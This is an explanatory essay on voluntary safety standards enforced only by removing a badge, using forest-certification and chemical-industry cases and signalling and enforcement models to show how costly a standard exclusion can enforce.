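# Safety standards whose only sanction is the loss of a voluntary badge

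## What does it mean for a standard to have no sanction except the loss of a badge?

A voluntary standard is a set of rules that a firm chooses to follow, usually to earn something it can show to customers, investors or neighbours, such as a certificate, a logo or membership of an association. Such standards govern parts of forestry, fishing, chemicals and clothing, and the companies that build the most capable AI models have made similar safety commitments. Many of these standards require more than the law does. A firm can therefore break one without breaking any law, and the body that wrote the standard can usually do nothing harsher than withdraw the certificate.

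In May 2018 the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), a non-profit whose logo marks wood from responsibly managed forests, suspended the wood flooring company DuChateau's right to use that logo for at least 12 months, because it had been selling uncertified flooring as FSC-certified. DuChateau could still make and sell flooring, but according to FloorDaily's *DuChateau’s FSC Certification Suspended*, it had to take the logo off its website, packaging, shop displays and samples.

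Mongabay's *Dutch importers linked to suspect Amazon timber, investigation finds* (2026) reports that officials caught employees of Samise, a Brazilian logging company, hiding the origin of more than 600 logs. The employees had sanded off and replaced the logs' identification numbers, a common way to conceal illegal felling. The authorities suspended Samise's operations, fined it, and on 18 June 2026 permanently ended its concession in a national forest. Earthsight, a group that investigates environmental crime, puts the fines at about 7 million reais. FSC's *Company Response* (2026) confirms that by 24 March 2026 Samise also no longer held its FSC certificate. Losing the certificate alone would not have stopped Samise from logging or from selling the wood to buyers who did not ask for the FSC logo, but losing the concession barred it from logging in that forest.

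A *badge* is any certificate, logo, membership or signatory status that a firm can choose to hold and that outsiders take as a sign that it meets a standard. An *exclusion-only sanction* is the refusal or removal of the badge, with no fine, damages or ban on doing business. The term describes only what the scheme itself can do. Courts and ministries may punish the same conduct for their own reasons, as they did with Samise, which makes it hard to tell how much of the firm's trouble came from losing the logo. That effect is easier to isolate in DuChateau's case.

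### Where exclusion sits among sanctions

*Industry Codes of Practice*, Nash's survey of the environmental codes of American trade associations from the early 2000s, plots each code on two axes. The first ranks sanctions from weak to strong: introspection, peer pressure, disclosure to peers, expulsion, public disclosure, and mandatory fines. The second ranks monitoring from weak to strong, starting with firms that check themselves and ending with public review. The table below adapts the first axis and extends it to the harshest penalty a state can impose on a business, short of imprisoning its managers. The trade association examples are Nash's.

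| Sanction | An instance | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Private advice | Association staff contact a lagging member and urge it to do more | Voluntary body |
| Disclosure to peers | In 2000 the American chemical manufacturers' association decides to rank its 191 members and send the ranking to all of them | Voluntary body |
| Public naming | FSC's public database shows that a firm's certificate is suspended | Voluntary body, press or state |
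| Suspension | DuChateau loses the FSC logo for at least 12 months | Voluntary body |
| Withdrawal or expulsion | The American chemical distributors' association ends the membership of nine firms that refuse an on-site audit | Voluntary body |
| Fine | Samise owes about 7 million reais | Mostly the state |
| Loss of the right to operate | Brazil ends Samise's forest concession | State |

The order of these sanctions is debatable. Nash ranks public disclosure above expulsion, and the distributors' case suggests why. Their association said it had ended some memberships but refused to say whose, and customers cannot act on an expulsion they never hear about. FSC, by contrast, updates the firm's status in its public database and requires the suspended firm to write to its certified customers within three days.

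Monitoring matters at least as much as the level of sanction a scheme has reached. The distributors' association suspended several members for missing a self-assessment deadline in 1992 (all later complied and rejoined), ended three memberships in 1995 over a review of written policies, and ended nine more over the on-site audits it voted for in 1998. All of these firms had failed to submit to a check. A firm that took the audit and did badly had a year to fix the problems and had to pay for a second visit. By April 2000, the auditors had made more than 120 visits and found three firms that needed a second visit.

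Researchers disagree about how much compliance depends on sanctions. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013), a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, names three "swords" against members who shirk: outside audits, disclosure and sanctions. It also describes a sociological school that relies on shared norms and on firms teaching one another, with the United Nations' Global Compact, a corporate responsibility programme, as the model. Some firms, especially small ones, fall short because they do not know how to comply, and taking away their badge punishes them without teaching them how.

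### What a scheme can withhold, and how a firm comes to be without it

A badge can be a certificate, a membership or a place on a list of signatories, and badges differ in who vouches for the firm. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes the standard vocabulary of auditing, reserves the word "certification" for a statement by a third party that is independent of the firm and has no interest in using its product. When the firm vouches for itself, ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020) uses the word "declaration".

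A firm that loses its membership in an association also loses the services that come with it, such as training, market information and group discounts. It still benefits from the association's lobbying, which helps even firms that never joined. Signatory status is the weakest of the three badges. A firm endorses a published text, such as the principles of the Coalition for Environmentally Responsible Economies. Unless the scheme adds its own audits, the signature rests on the firm's word, and it may be nobody's job to notice a breach.

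A firm can lack a badge because the scheme refused its application, suspended the badge or permanently took it away, or because the firm let it lapse. Suspension is temporary. DNV, a large certification company, sets a time limit on it in its *Procedure for suspension and withdrawal of certificate*, and the suspension ends in either restoration or withdrawal. *Withdrawal* is the permanent loss of a certificate, and *expulsion* is the permanent loss of a membership. A badge *lapses* when the firm resigns or does not renew.

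Official records often don't distinguish between companies that lost their certificates and companies that gave them up. FSC's *General Requirements for Certification Bodies* (2025) applies the status "terminated" when either side cancels the agreement, and ISO likewise counts a withdrawal at the client's own request as a withdrawal. FSC described Samise's certification as terminated, which under its own definition could mean that either the auditors or the company ended it. Counting all ended certificates will therefore overstate the number of punishments.

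It can also understate them, because a firm may resign when it expects to be expelled. Some members reportedly left the American chemical manufacturers' association when it pressed them to improve, while the association maintained that it had expelled nobody. To outsiders, such a resignation looks the same as one over high dues.

A firm that has lost its FSC certificate may apply again unless FSC has given it the harsher status of "terminated and blocked", which bars it from the FSC system. When it reapplies, it must disclose any forestry certification it applied for or held in the previous five years.

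### Who writes the rules, who checks and who decides

The *scheme owner* writes the standard and owns the badge. It may be a trade association, a campaigning organisation, a government or a mixture of these. The *certification body* is the firm that audits companies against the standard and issues, suspends or withdraws their certificates. In small schemes, one organisation may do both jobs.

FSC writes the forest standard, independent companies audit against it, and another organisation, Assurance Services International, oversees the auditors. FSC can still act directly, because a firm needs a licence for the FSC trademarks before it can hold a certificate. FSC suspended DuChateau's licence, and the firm lost its certificate as a result. With Samise, FSC left the decision to the certification body, a Brazilian organisation called Imaflora. Earthsight asked why Imaflora had kept the certificate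 in force in January 2024, when the auditors had recommended suspension over serious unresolved failings. FSC answered that such decisions were the certification body's responsibility.

The company under audit normally pays the auditor, so a certification body that withdraws a certificate loses a paying client. DNV lists unpaid fees among its grounds for suspending a certificate, alongside serious failures to meet the standard. The client often controls the audit report as well. In both of the American chemical programmes that Nash examined most closely, the audited company owned the report and chose who could read it.

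A group of 18 manufacturers arranged this differently for distributors that handle especially dangerous chemicals. They paid for separate inspections and could read the results before signing or renewing a contract. The inspectors looked at how workers actually unloaded a truck, whereas ordinary auditors checked only whether a written procedure existed.

An auditor can also act only on what it knows. Brazil's authorities first suspended Samise's logging between May and July 2023. According to Imaflora's *Company Response* (2026), Samise did not tell Imaflora, its auditor, which learned of the trouble only in August, after a second government order. Imaflora suspended the certificate within the week. FSC has no specific rule requiring certified companies to report such orders, so Samise kept its badge for some weeks after the state first stopped its logging.

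### What exclusion can take away

An *excludable benefit* goes only to badge holders, so a firm loses it when it loses the badge. The right to print the FSC logo on a box of flooring is an example. *Shared reputation* is the public standing of a whole industry, which helps or harms every firm in it, whether or not the firm holds a badge. After the gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, the public thought worse of chemical companies that had nothing to do with it.

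Expelling a firm takes away only the benefits that a programme can reserve for its members. If a trade association's programme raises the standing of the whole industry, an expelled firm still benefits. The firm also stays in business, and its next accident will hurt the remaining members as much as it would have before. An association that set up its programme to repair a shared reputation therefore has good reason to keep bad performers inside, where it can at least talk to them. Similarly, Potoski and Prakash note that some industry schemes aim for universal membership because no firm can be excluded from the benefits of an industry's good name, and the sponsors would rather have every firm contribute.

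Keeping every member in a scheme carries risks. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox's statistical study of the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, describes the two that economists fear most. *Adverse selection* is the tendency of firms with the most to hide to join a scheme that does not screen its members. For example, a company with a leaking storage tank might join so that its lawyers can point to the membership after an accident. *Moral hazard* is the tendency of firms to do less once they hold a badge, if nobody checks. A company might get its certificate and then put off buying the filter it had planned. A scheme can address adverse selection by refusing applicants, but to address moral hazard it has to keep checking its members and be willing to expel them.

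### Why a voluntary body can do little more than exclude

A trade association's power over a company, unlike a regulator's, depends on the company's agreement. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) contrasts modern associations with older communities that governed themselves more roughly. In some New England harbours, lobstermen cut the buoys off the traps of a neighbour who overfished. A company that sabotaged a competitor in this way would be committing a crime, and antitrust law restricts many of the milder penalties that companies might jointly impose on a competitor. Associations are left with punishments that the offender accepts, and it can escape these at any time by resigning.

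The value of the badge to a member roughly limits any penalty a voluntary association can impose, even if its rules provide for fines. A member facing a $50,000 fine would pay if membership were worth more than that to it and resign if it were worth less. The association could reserve the right to sue members who resign without paying, but firms could then decline to join. The association also has a reason to keep penalties well below this limit, because it depends on dues and loses a dues-paying member with each expulsion.

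How much the threat of exclusion can achieve then depends on three quantities. The first is what the badge is worth to the firm that holds it, counting only the benefits that can be withheld from firms without it. This can change quickly. In September 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that they would require their direct suppliers to hold certificates under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, which made the certificate worth as much as the contract to those suppliers. The second is how likely a firm that breaks the standard is to lose the badge, which depends on whether anyone finds out and whether they are willing to act. The third is what compliance costs. For ISO 14001, Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* gives a range of $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility just to set up the management system and have an outsider audit it,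 and an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency told Potoski and Prakash that large facilities spend about $1 million.

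## What does a badge tell outsiders, and when does it tell them nothing?

A badge's value to a firm comes mostly from what outsiders conclude from it. A homeowner choosing a floor cannot see how the loggers treated the forest, and people living near a chemical plant cannot inspect its valves. If the badge does not help them tell careful firms from careless ones, they have no reason to favour a firm that holds it, and losing it does a firm little harm.

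### Markets where buyers cannot see quality

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, worked out what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. For example, used cars might be worth anywhere from nothing to $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly across that range, and 50% more to buyers. If everyone could see quality, every car could be sold at a profit to both sides. But when buyers cannot see it, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell at that price. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody pays $1,000. At $750, those averages fall to $375 and about $560. Whatever the price, buyers value the average car on offer at less than the price, so no cars sell. Dishonest sellers therefore do more harm than the sum of what they take from their customers, because they also drive honest sellers out.

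Akerlof lists several remedies. A guarantee moves the risk of a bad product to the seller. A brand name gives customers "a means of retaliation", since they can stop buying from a firm that disappoints them. Licences and certificates indicate quality in advance. A badge whose only sanction is exclusion comes with no guarantee, because the scheme pays nobody when a certified firm does harm. It works more like a brand name, but buyers of certified wood may never find out that it came from a badly run forest, so somebody else has to inspect the firm and retaliate for them.

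Van der Schaar and Zhang (2015), in *A dynamic model of certification and reputation*, find that without certification, the market's learning through reputation can stall, and good firms may have to leave.

Akerlof's buyers have trouble choosing a seller. King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, add that buyers also have trouble knowing what a supplier does after they choose it. Ford, for example, could not observe whether the tyre maker Bridgestone-Firestone was keeping up its quality controls. Those controls broke down at one plant during a strike, and the faulty tyres cost both companies heavily. King and colleagues expect firms to seek certification where buyers know least or have most to fear, such as when buyers are far away or abroad, or when a long contract has weakened the supplier's reasons to improve. Elfenbein and McManus (2013), in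 *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, found that the "top rated seller" badge on eBay's British site helped sellers with short records more than those with long ones, which fits the idea that certification matters more when buyers know less.

What outsiders can learn from a badge also depends on what the auditors check. ISO 14001 covers a firm's procedures, such as setting environmental objectives and training staff, but sets no limit on its pollution. A buyer can still take the certificate as a sign of a cleaner factory if the procedures reduce pollution, or if cleaner firms find the certificate easier to get.

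### When only safe firms want the badge

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) uses the example of education to show that a certificate can reveal quality without improving it. Suppose that some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, and that any amount of education costs the less productive workers twice as much in money and effort as it costs the more productive. Employers pay 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else, so qualifying raises a worker's pay by 1. If qualifying costs the less productive workers 1.5 and the more productive 0.75, only the more productive will do it. This confirms the employers' expectations, even though the education has not made anyone more productive.

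The condition for a safety badge follows in the same way. Let *b* be the yearly value of the badge to a firm when outsiders believe that its holders are safe. Let *s* be the yearly cost of meeting the standard for a safe firm, and *u* the cost for an unsafe one, which may have older equipment or badly trained staff. The safe firm takes the badge if *s* is at most *b*, and the unsafe firm stays away if *u* is more than *b*. The badge therefore *separates* the two firms when

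*s* ≤ *b* < *u*

If both costs are below *b*, both firms take the badge and the signal *pools*, meaning outsiders cannot use it to tell the firms apart.

If the badge is worth 100 and compliance costs the safe firm 40 and the unsafe firm 160, the safe firm gains 60 by complying and the unsafe firm would lose 60, so only the safe firm holds the badge. A standard half as demanding would cost them 20 and 80, and both would comply. Outsiders could no longer use the badge to tell the firms apart, although both would be meeting the standard. A standard three times as demanding would cost the safe firm 120, and neither firm would hold the badge.

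Suppose the unsafe firm can instead get the badge without doing the work, for example by writing procedures that its staff never follow and showing them to an auditor who checks only documents. If either firm can do this at a cost of 20, the yearly gains are as follows.

| | Safe firm | Unsafe firm |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the standard | 100 − 40 = 60 | 100 − 160 = −60 |
| Fakes compliance | 100 − 20 = 80 | 100 − 20 = 80 |
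| Goes without the badge | 0 | 0 |

The unsafe firm now takes the badge too, so outsiders can't use it to tell the two firms apart. The badge separates them only if faking compliance costs more than *b* as well. The safe firm also has a reason to stop doing the safety work, which is the moral hazard that King and Lenox feared in Responsible Care.

The badge's value then falls, because outsiders who realise that every firm holds it will pay only what the average holder is worth. If half the firms are safe, and outsiders would assume that a firm without the badge was unsafe, the badge is worth 50, and a safe firm that still does the work keeps 10 after its cost of 40. If only three firms in ten are safe, the badge is worth 30, which doesn't cover that cost. Safe firms that refuse to fake the work then give up the badge, as owners of good cars leave Akerlof's market, and only unsafe firms still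 hold it.

### Why faking has to be expensive

Paperwork is cheap, so most of the cost of faking has to come from the risk of losing the badge. Suppose auditors expose a faker with probability *q* before the badge has earned it anything. The unsafe firm's expected gain is then 100 × (1 − *q*) − 20, and faking pays until *q* reaches 80%. The detection rate has to be this high because an exposed firm loses only the 20 it spent. If exposure also costs it 100 in trust that it would have kept by never claiming to be safe, faking pays only until *q* reaches 40%.

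When *q* is zero, faking costs only the original 20, so safe and unsafe firms alike get the badge. A scheme that would never withdraw a badge therefore gives its members no reason to comply and outsiders no reason to trust them. Diplomas work in Spence's model even though universities rarely revoke them, because students bear the cost before they graduate and their ability lasts. A firm's safety, by contrast, can lapse the day after the audit.

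However, a threat can work without being carried out. A scheme that has withdrawn no badges may have members who all comply or auditors who never look. To tell which, outsiders need to know how the auditors check and what would happen to a firm that failed.

King and colleagues warn that a firm can hold a badge without following the practice it stands for. They cite earlier research on companies that announced long-term incentive plans for their managers and then did not use them. Independent audits reduce this risk, but they cannot stop a firm from changing its practices after it is certified. If this happens often enough, buyers can no longer learn anything about a firm from its certification.

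The certifier may also prefer to tell outsiders less. *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets* models a certifier whose greater accuracy attracts good sellers but can repel bad ones, who also pay fees. Beyond some point, a better reputation for accuracy lowers the certifier's profit, so it may let its accuracy fall. Competition from another certifier limits this decline when each seller uses only one certifier, but can worsen it when sellers collect several certificates.

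Outsiders have one clue that is easy to check, the number of badge holders. Van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010), in a model also titled *Green Clubs*, conclude that when a scheme monitors its members imperfectly, much depends on whether consumers can infer that it has grown too large for its standard to be credible. Elfenbein and McManus found that eBay's badge brought larger gains in product categories where few other sellers held it. A rare badge may just help a seller stand out, though, so the finding does not show that buyers judged how strict eBay was.

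### When silence is bad news

Outsiders might also learn something from a firm that shows no badge. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that outsiders should assume the worst about such a firm. Suppose ten firms have safety grades from 1 to 10, and each can prove its grade for free. If all of them stay silent, outsiders assume the average, 5.5, so every firm above the average gains by proving its grade. The average of the silent firms then falls, which gives the best of those remaining a reason to prove their grades too. This continues until only the firm with grade 1 is silent, and outsiders can infer its grade from its silence. Economists call this process *unravelling*. If it worked everywhere, governments would not need to require firms to disclose their grades.

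Fewer firms prove their grade when proof costs money. Suppose ten firms have grades from 1 to 10, and a certificate costs as much as three grades are worth. The firms with grades 8, 9 and 10 still buy one. The other seven have an average grade of 4, so the firm with grade 7 has no reason to buy a certificate that would gain it only three grades. The firms without certificates then include those with grades 6 and 7, which are both above the overall average of 5.5.

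The argument also assumes that outsiders know the badge exists and expect good firms to hold it. Surveys have found that shoppers understand the European Union's Flower label much less well than several national and regional labels, and in some product categories no large manufacturer carried it. A shopper who saw no Flower on any leading detergent could conclude either that the standard was very strict or that manufacturers were ignoring it, and the evidence pointed to the second explanation. A firm that everyone already trusts may also decline a badge to save the fee.

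Mexico's environmental inspectorate treated the lack of a badge as a warning. Its Clean Industry certificate went to plants that paid for an independent audit and met the legal emissions limits, and it exempted them from inspection for at least two years. The number of certified plants grew from 228 in 2000 to 2,568 in 2007. Foster and Gutierrez (2016), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Voluntary Certification*, conclude that plants with low compliance costs were the most likely to certify and that inspectors then concentrated on the rest. Satellite estimates of local air quality suggest that the programme had little effect on certified plants' emissions but reduced emissions overall, because inspections became better targeted. However, inspectors could fine uncertified plants, so the programme shows that a missing badge can inform a regulator but not whether the badge would have achieved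 anything without the fines.

### Labels of unknown strictness

Buyers who recognise a logo may still not know how hard it was to earn. Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon (2011) show in *Label Confusion* that even a little uncertainty about this can reduce or remove a firm's gain from taking a label. A label may mean that the product is better than the buyer thought or that the standard is easier to meet, so the buyer has to revise both estimates. A low-emission sticker on a small hybrid suggests that the car is clean, but on a large SUV it suggests that the standard is lenient. They call this the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke about not wanting to join a club that would have him as a member.

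In their simplest example, a product's quality and the label's standard are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so buyers start with an estimate of 1/2 for both. Seeing a label raises their estimate of quality to 2/3 and lowers their estimate of the standard to 1/3. If they expected a label and see none, they estimate quality at 1/3. Having the label instead of lacking it therefore raises the estimate of quality by 1/3, whereas the gain would be 1/2 if buyers knew the standard. A firm that had to pay 0.4 for certification would get the label if buyers knew the standard, but if they didn't, it would decline the label however good its product was.

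When certification is cheaper, whether firms take the label can depend on what buyers expect. If it costs between 1/6 and 1/3 and buyers expect qualifying firms to take the label, those firms will take it, because going without would drop them to 1/3. If buyers expect nobody to take it, a firm without the label stays at 1/2, and the rise to 2/3 is not worth the fee. So the same label at the same price can be used by every good firm in one market and by none in another.

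The effect is strongest for firms with very bad or very good reputations. Buyers who see a notorious polluter with a label think less of the label, and buyers who see an admired firm without one assume the standard is extremely hard to meet. A polluter that has really improved therefore gains little from an obscure badge but a great deal from one whose standard buyers know. The Mexican programme fits this part of the model. Certification was more common in industries such as cement and explosives than in coffee or wood products, and the inspectors knew exactly what the certificate meant.

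More labels make the confusion worse. Of the 363 environmental labels listed in one directory, campaigning and other non-profit groups ran 209, industry groups 59, governments 53 and profit-making companies 42. FSC's logo looks much like that of the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, which the timber industry backs. If buyers cannot rank the labels, any one of them proves only that the firm met the easiest standard. With ten labels in the example above, buyers' estimate for a labelled product falls from 0.67 to about 0.54, barely above the 0.5 they assumed at the start. Firms may still go on paying for labels, because buyers' estimate for a product with none of the ten is about 0.08.

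If buyers judge a label by the firms that carry it, a firm with a bad reputation gains by copying an admired competitor's label, and the admired firm gains by choosing a different one, even one that is easier to earn. Harbaugh and colleagues suggest making one label the obvious choice, so that buyers expect every firm that qualifies to carry it and think less of firms that don't. They add that campaigners might do better to accept a somewhat weaker standard if its label is more likely to become the obvious choice.

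The model is about shoppers, and the effect should be weaker for buyers such as a car maker choosing suppliers, who have reason to look up what a certificate requires. The model also takes quality as given and assumes that no firm can show a label it has not earned, so it leaves out the improvements a badge might cause and the faking that can ruin it.

### What a withdrawal adds

A firm may lack a badge because it is unsafe, or because it never found the fee worthwhile. Outsiders can narrow down the reason if they know that the badge was withdrawn. Suppose 600 firms have never held a badge and 200 of them are safe. To an outsider, each has a one in three chance of being safe. Auditors withdraw the badge from another 22 firms for breaking the standard, but 2 of these are safe and were misjudged. An outsider who learns that a firm is one of the 22 should put its chance of being safe at about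 9%.

The inference depends on knowing why a firm no longer has its badge. Suppose that another 30 firms, all safe, give up their badges to save money, and that the public register marks all 52 firms "terminated". About 62% of the firms with that mark are safe, so the mark is a better sign of safety than never having held a badge. A register that mixes punishments with resignations, as FSC's can, may therefore protect the firms that the scheme meant to punish.

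Firms can also lose a badge because the standard has changed. When eBay made its badge harder to earn, many sellers lost it. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), in *Certification, Reputation and Entry*, found that more new sellers entered afterwards, especially in markets where more existing sellers had lost the badge. One likely reason is that newcomers, who start without a badge, looked better to buyers once many decent sellers also lacked one.

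*Dynamic Certification and Reputation for Quality* (Marinovic, Skrzypacz and Varas, 2018) models how a firm's history should affect what outsiders believe. In the model, a firm's quality is high or low, and only the firm can see it. Investment makes high quality more likely, and the firm can pay for a certificate that reveals its current quality. If outsiders expect high-quality firms to renew their certificates, they conclude that a firm that doesn't renew has low quality.

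Suppose first that outsiders judge the firm only by its current reputation. A firm that has let its certificate lapse is then in the same position as an uncertified firm known to have low quality. Certification does little good in this case, because the firm stops investing as soon as it is certified. If outsiders believed it was still investing, its reputation would never fall far enough for it to need another certificate, and without the prospect of another check it would have no reason to invest.

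An industry scheme that takes each firm's history into account can do better. In the best arrangement that Marinovic and colleagues find, certified firms must renew at fixed intervals, and a firm that misses one renewal is permanently excluded. A new firm that fails its first attempt can try again, as long as certification is cheap, because it may have invested and been unlucky. In the model, however, a firm that has reached high quality keeps it as long as it invests fully, so a missed renewal shows that the firm chose to stop investing fully.

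Real firms can fail through bad luck even after years of care, for instance when a supplier deceives them, so permanent exclusion would sometimes punish careful firms. The model also covers only firms that do not renew, and assumes that none of them can fake quality. An auditor who removes a certificate before it expires has usually found a fault, so early removal should be stronger evidence against a firm than a missed renewal, unless the reason was an unpaid bill.

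The time between checks also affects whether firms invest. If checks are too far apart, newly certified firms relax, because investing now will have little effect on the next one. Checks that are too frequent also remove the reason to invest, because the cost of repeated certification uses up the profit from a good reputation. American doctors complained of this when the organisation behind their voluntary specialist certificates decided in 2014 to require renewal every two to five years instead of every ten. More than 20,000 signed a petition to go back to ten.

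## How costly a standard can the threat of exclusion enforce?

A firm that holds a badge can save money this year by quietly ignoring the standard, but it risks losing what the badge would earn in later years. The *enforceable cost* is the highest yearly cost of compliance that a firm will bear rather than run this risk.

Telser's *A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (1987) describes agreements that no court or other third party enforces. The only remedy for a breach is to end the agreement, so each party compares what it would gain by breaking the terms with the future benefits it would lose if the other party found out. A badge holder faces the same choice when the only sanction is exclusion.

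### Deriving the limit

Suppose the badge earns a firm *b* a year and compliance costs it *c* a year. A firm that ignores the standard saves *c* a year, but each year the scheme has a probability *p* of catching it and permanently removing the badge at the end of the year. The firm values money a year from now at a fraction *d* of money today. If *d* is 0.9, 100 next year is worth 90 now.

A firm that complies for good earns *b* − *c* every year. In today's money this adds up to

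(*b* − *c*)(1 + *d* + *d*² + …) = (*b* − *c*) / (1 − *d*)

A firm that cheats until the scheme catches it earns the full *b* this year, but has only a 1 − *p* chance of still holding the badge next year. Each further year is therefore worth *d*(1 − *p*) times the one before, and the total is

*b* / (1 − *d*(1 − *p*))

The firm complies only if the total from complying is at least as large as the total from cheating. Solving for *c* gives

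*c* ≤ *b* × *dp* / (1 − *d* + *dp*)

The right-hand side is the enforceable cost. Van 't Veld and Kotchen derive an equivalent condition in their model of environmental programmes, for the case where inspections come at the end of each period. The table below shows the enforceable cost when *b* is 100 and *d* is 0.9.

| Yearly chance of losing the badge (*p*) | Enforceable cost | Badge value needed for each 1 of compliance cost |
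|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 47 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 82 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 90 | 1.1 |

A firm whose compliance costs 40 would therefore cheat if the yearly chance of losing the badge were 2%, and comply if it were 10%. Even certain detection can enforce only a standard that costs up to 90, because a cheating firm keeps its first year's earnings. If inspectors came at the start of the year, certain detection could enforce a standard that costs up to the full 100.

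Impatient firms are harder to deter. If a firm is close to bankruptcy, or expects customers to lose interest in the badge, its *d* might be 0.7. With a 10% yearly chance of losing the badge, the enforceable cost then falls from 47 to 19.

### Why auditing cannot lift the ceiling

The fraction that multiplies *b* is never more than 1, so the enforceable cost can never exceed *b*. If compliance costs a firm 160 a year and the badge earns it 100, the firm loses 60 by complying and can stop the loss by giving up the badge. Better auditing makes cheating riskier but does not make the badge worth more, so no amount of auditing can enforce a standard that costs more than the badge is worth.

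A fine has no such ceiling in principle. A firm that faces a 10% chance each year of a fine of 3,000 loses 300 a year on average by cheating, so it would rather spend anything up to 300 a year on compliance. If that is too little, the legislature can raise the fine. In practice, a firm cannot pay more than it owns, and courts may reject a fine that is out of proportion to the offence. But the firm cannot escape the fine by handing back the badge, and a scheme owner has no comparable way to raise *b* because it depends mostly on customers and other outsiders.

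### Catching a breach and acting on it

The probability *p* is the chance that auditors detect a breach multiplied by the chance that the scheme owner acts on it. If auditors detect a cheat in 40% of years and the scheme owner acts on a quarter of those cases, *p* is 10% and the enforceable cost is 47. Doubling the detection rate would raise the enforceable cost to 64, and acting on every case would raise it to 78.

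The cost of detecting violations depends on what the badge certifies. Van 't Veld and Kotchen point out that a single inspection may be enough for a low-flow toilet, because the claim is about its design. Checking that coffee grew in the shade or that loggers harvested wood sustainably takes repeated visits.

They also explain why a scheme owner may find it hard to keep a promise to inspect members and expel cheats. If all members comply, the owner is tempted to save money on inspections, and if it catches a cheat, it is tempted to negotiate instead of expelling the member. It therefore has to commit itself in advance, for example by leaving the decision to an outside auditor. This helps less when the audited firm pays the auditor, as is usual in forest certification.

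The formula also assumes that exclusion is permanent. If a firm that loses its badge gets it back after one year, as DuChateau could hope to do, it loses only one year's surplus. With *p* at 10%, the enforceable cost then drops from 47 to about 8, or to about 20 if the exclusion lasts three years.

### Only excludable benefits count

The value *b* is what the firm earns with the badge minus what it would earn without it. Suppose a chemical company gains 100 a year from its industry's safety programme, 70 from the industry's better reputation and 30 from customers who buy only from members. If expelled, the company would still benefit from the industry's reputation and lose only the 30, so at a 10% yearly chance of expulsion the programme can enforce a cost of about 14. In *The strength of weakness*, Green (2015) makes the same point about groups of countries that cooperate on climate change.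 Their usefulness depends on benefits that they can reserve for members, but in some of them it is unclear who is a member.

A badge can also be valuable because outsiders treat firms without it worse. Potoski and Prakash suggest that investors might ignore a chemical company's membership of a safety programme but punish a company that stayed out. They also cite a study of the 33/50 programme, in which the US Environmental Protection Agency invited companies to cut toxic emissions. The agency had promised participants no special treatment, but participation became more valuable because inspection rates fell by 6.6% for participants and rose by 8% for other firms.

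Customers may add less to a badge's value than surveys suggest. Each shopper can let others pay extra for clean production, since everyone breathes the same air whoever pays. Potoski and Prakash expect badges to do better when buyers also get something for themselves, such as lower electricity bills from appliances with the American Energy Star label.

### Resigning before expulsion

Public expulsion may cost a firm more than the badge's yearly earnings. Lenders may become wary and journalists may start asking questions. Suppose this causes a one-off loss *L*. The condition for compliance becomes

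*c* ≤ (*b* + (1 − *d*)*L*) × *dp* / (1 − *d* + *dp*), as long as *c* is no more than *b*

With *d* at 0.9, a one-off loss of 200 has the same effect as making the badge worth another 20 a year. If the chance of expulsion is 10%, this loss raises the enforceable cost from 47 to 57.

However, a firm that sees expulsion coming can resign and say that the dues were too high. If every cheat can do this in time, without suspicion, the enforceable cost goes back to 47. If half of them can, it is 52. The firms that reportedly left the American chemical manufacturers' association under pressure may have avoided public expulsion this way. A scheme owner could make resignation less attractive by announcing that a firm had left during an investigation. The chemical distributors' association gave up most of the deterrent effect of publicity when, as Nash reports, it refused to name the firms it had removed.

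The one-off loss doesn't raise the ceiling either, because a firm for which compliance costs 160 can still give up a badge worth 100. But the loss can change whether that firm cheats or leaves. The firm does better to keep the badge and cheat if it faces a 10% chance of losing 200, but to resign if it faces a 50% chance of losing 500. Strict auditing and public expulsions can therefore make the badge a better signal by ridding the scheme of dishonest members, but they don't make those firms any safer.

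Resigning can also be expensive. Potoski and Prakash note that members may have bought equipment useful only within the programme, and that outsiders may punish a firm for leaving. If leaving costs 200, a current member could accept compliance costs of up to 120 a year rather than resign, even though the badge earns it only 100. A scheme owner could exploit this by tightening the standard after firms have joined, and firms that foresee this may never join. To reassure them, a scheme can make its rules hard to change. ISO, for example, requires approval from two-thirds of the members that helped develop a standard and three-quarters of all voting members.

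### Strict standards and large memberships

Potoski and Prakash analyse voluntary programmes as *clubs*, using the economist James Buchanan's 1965 theory. A club provides something, such as a golf course, that members can share without using it up and that the club can withhold from outsiders. In an environmental programme, the shared good is the badge's reputation. The main burden on members is meeting the standard, and the dues may be small. Unlike a golf club, the programme aims to get members to produce something for everyone else, such as cleaner air.

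The value of the badge depends on how many firms hold it. A larger membership makes the badge better known, but if every firm in an industry is a member, the badge no longer distinguishes the better ones.

A stricter standard raises *c*, so some firms will cheat or leave, while a laxer one costs members less but also lowers *b*, because outsiders have less reason to reward members. The total benefit is the number of members multiplied by what each one does. Ten firms that each cut their emissions by 50 tonnes achieve as much as a hundred that each cut theirs by 5. The best standard therefore depends on how quickly firms leave as it gets stricter, and Potoski and Prakash call for more research on this. Some schemes offer several levels, as the LEED programme for buildings does with its Certified, Silver, Gold and Platinum ratings.

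Larger rewards do not always bring more members. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash found that the American government programmes offering the most relief from regulation tended to have the fewest members. They attribute this to the programmes' design. That explanation would fit the dilemma if the programmes with the largest rewards also had the strictest conditions.

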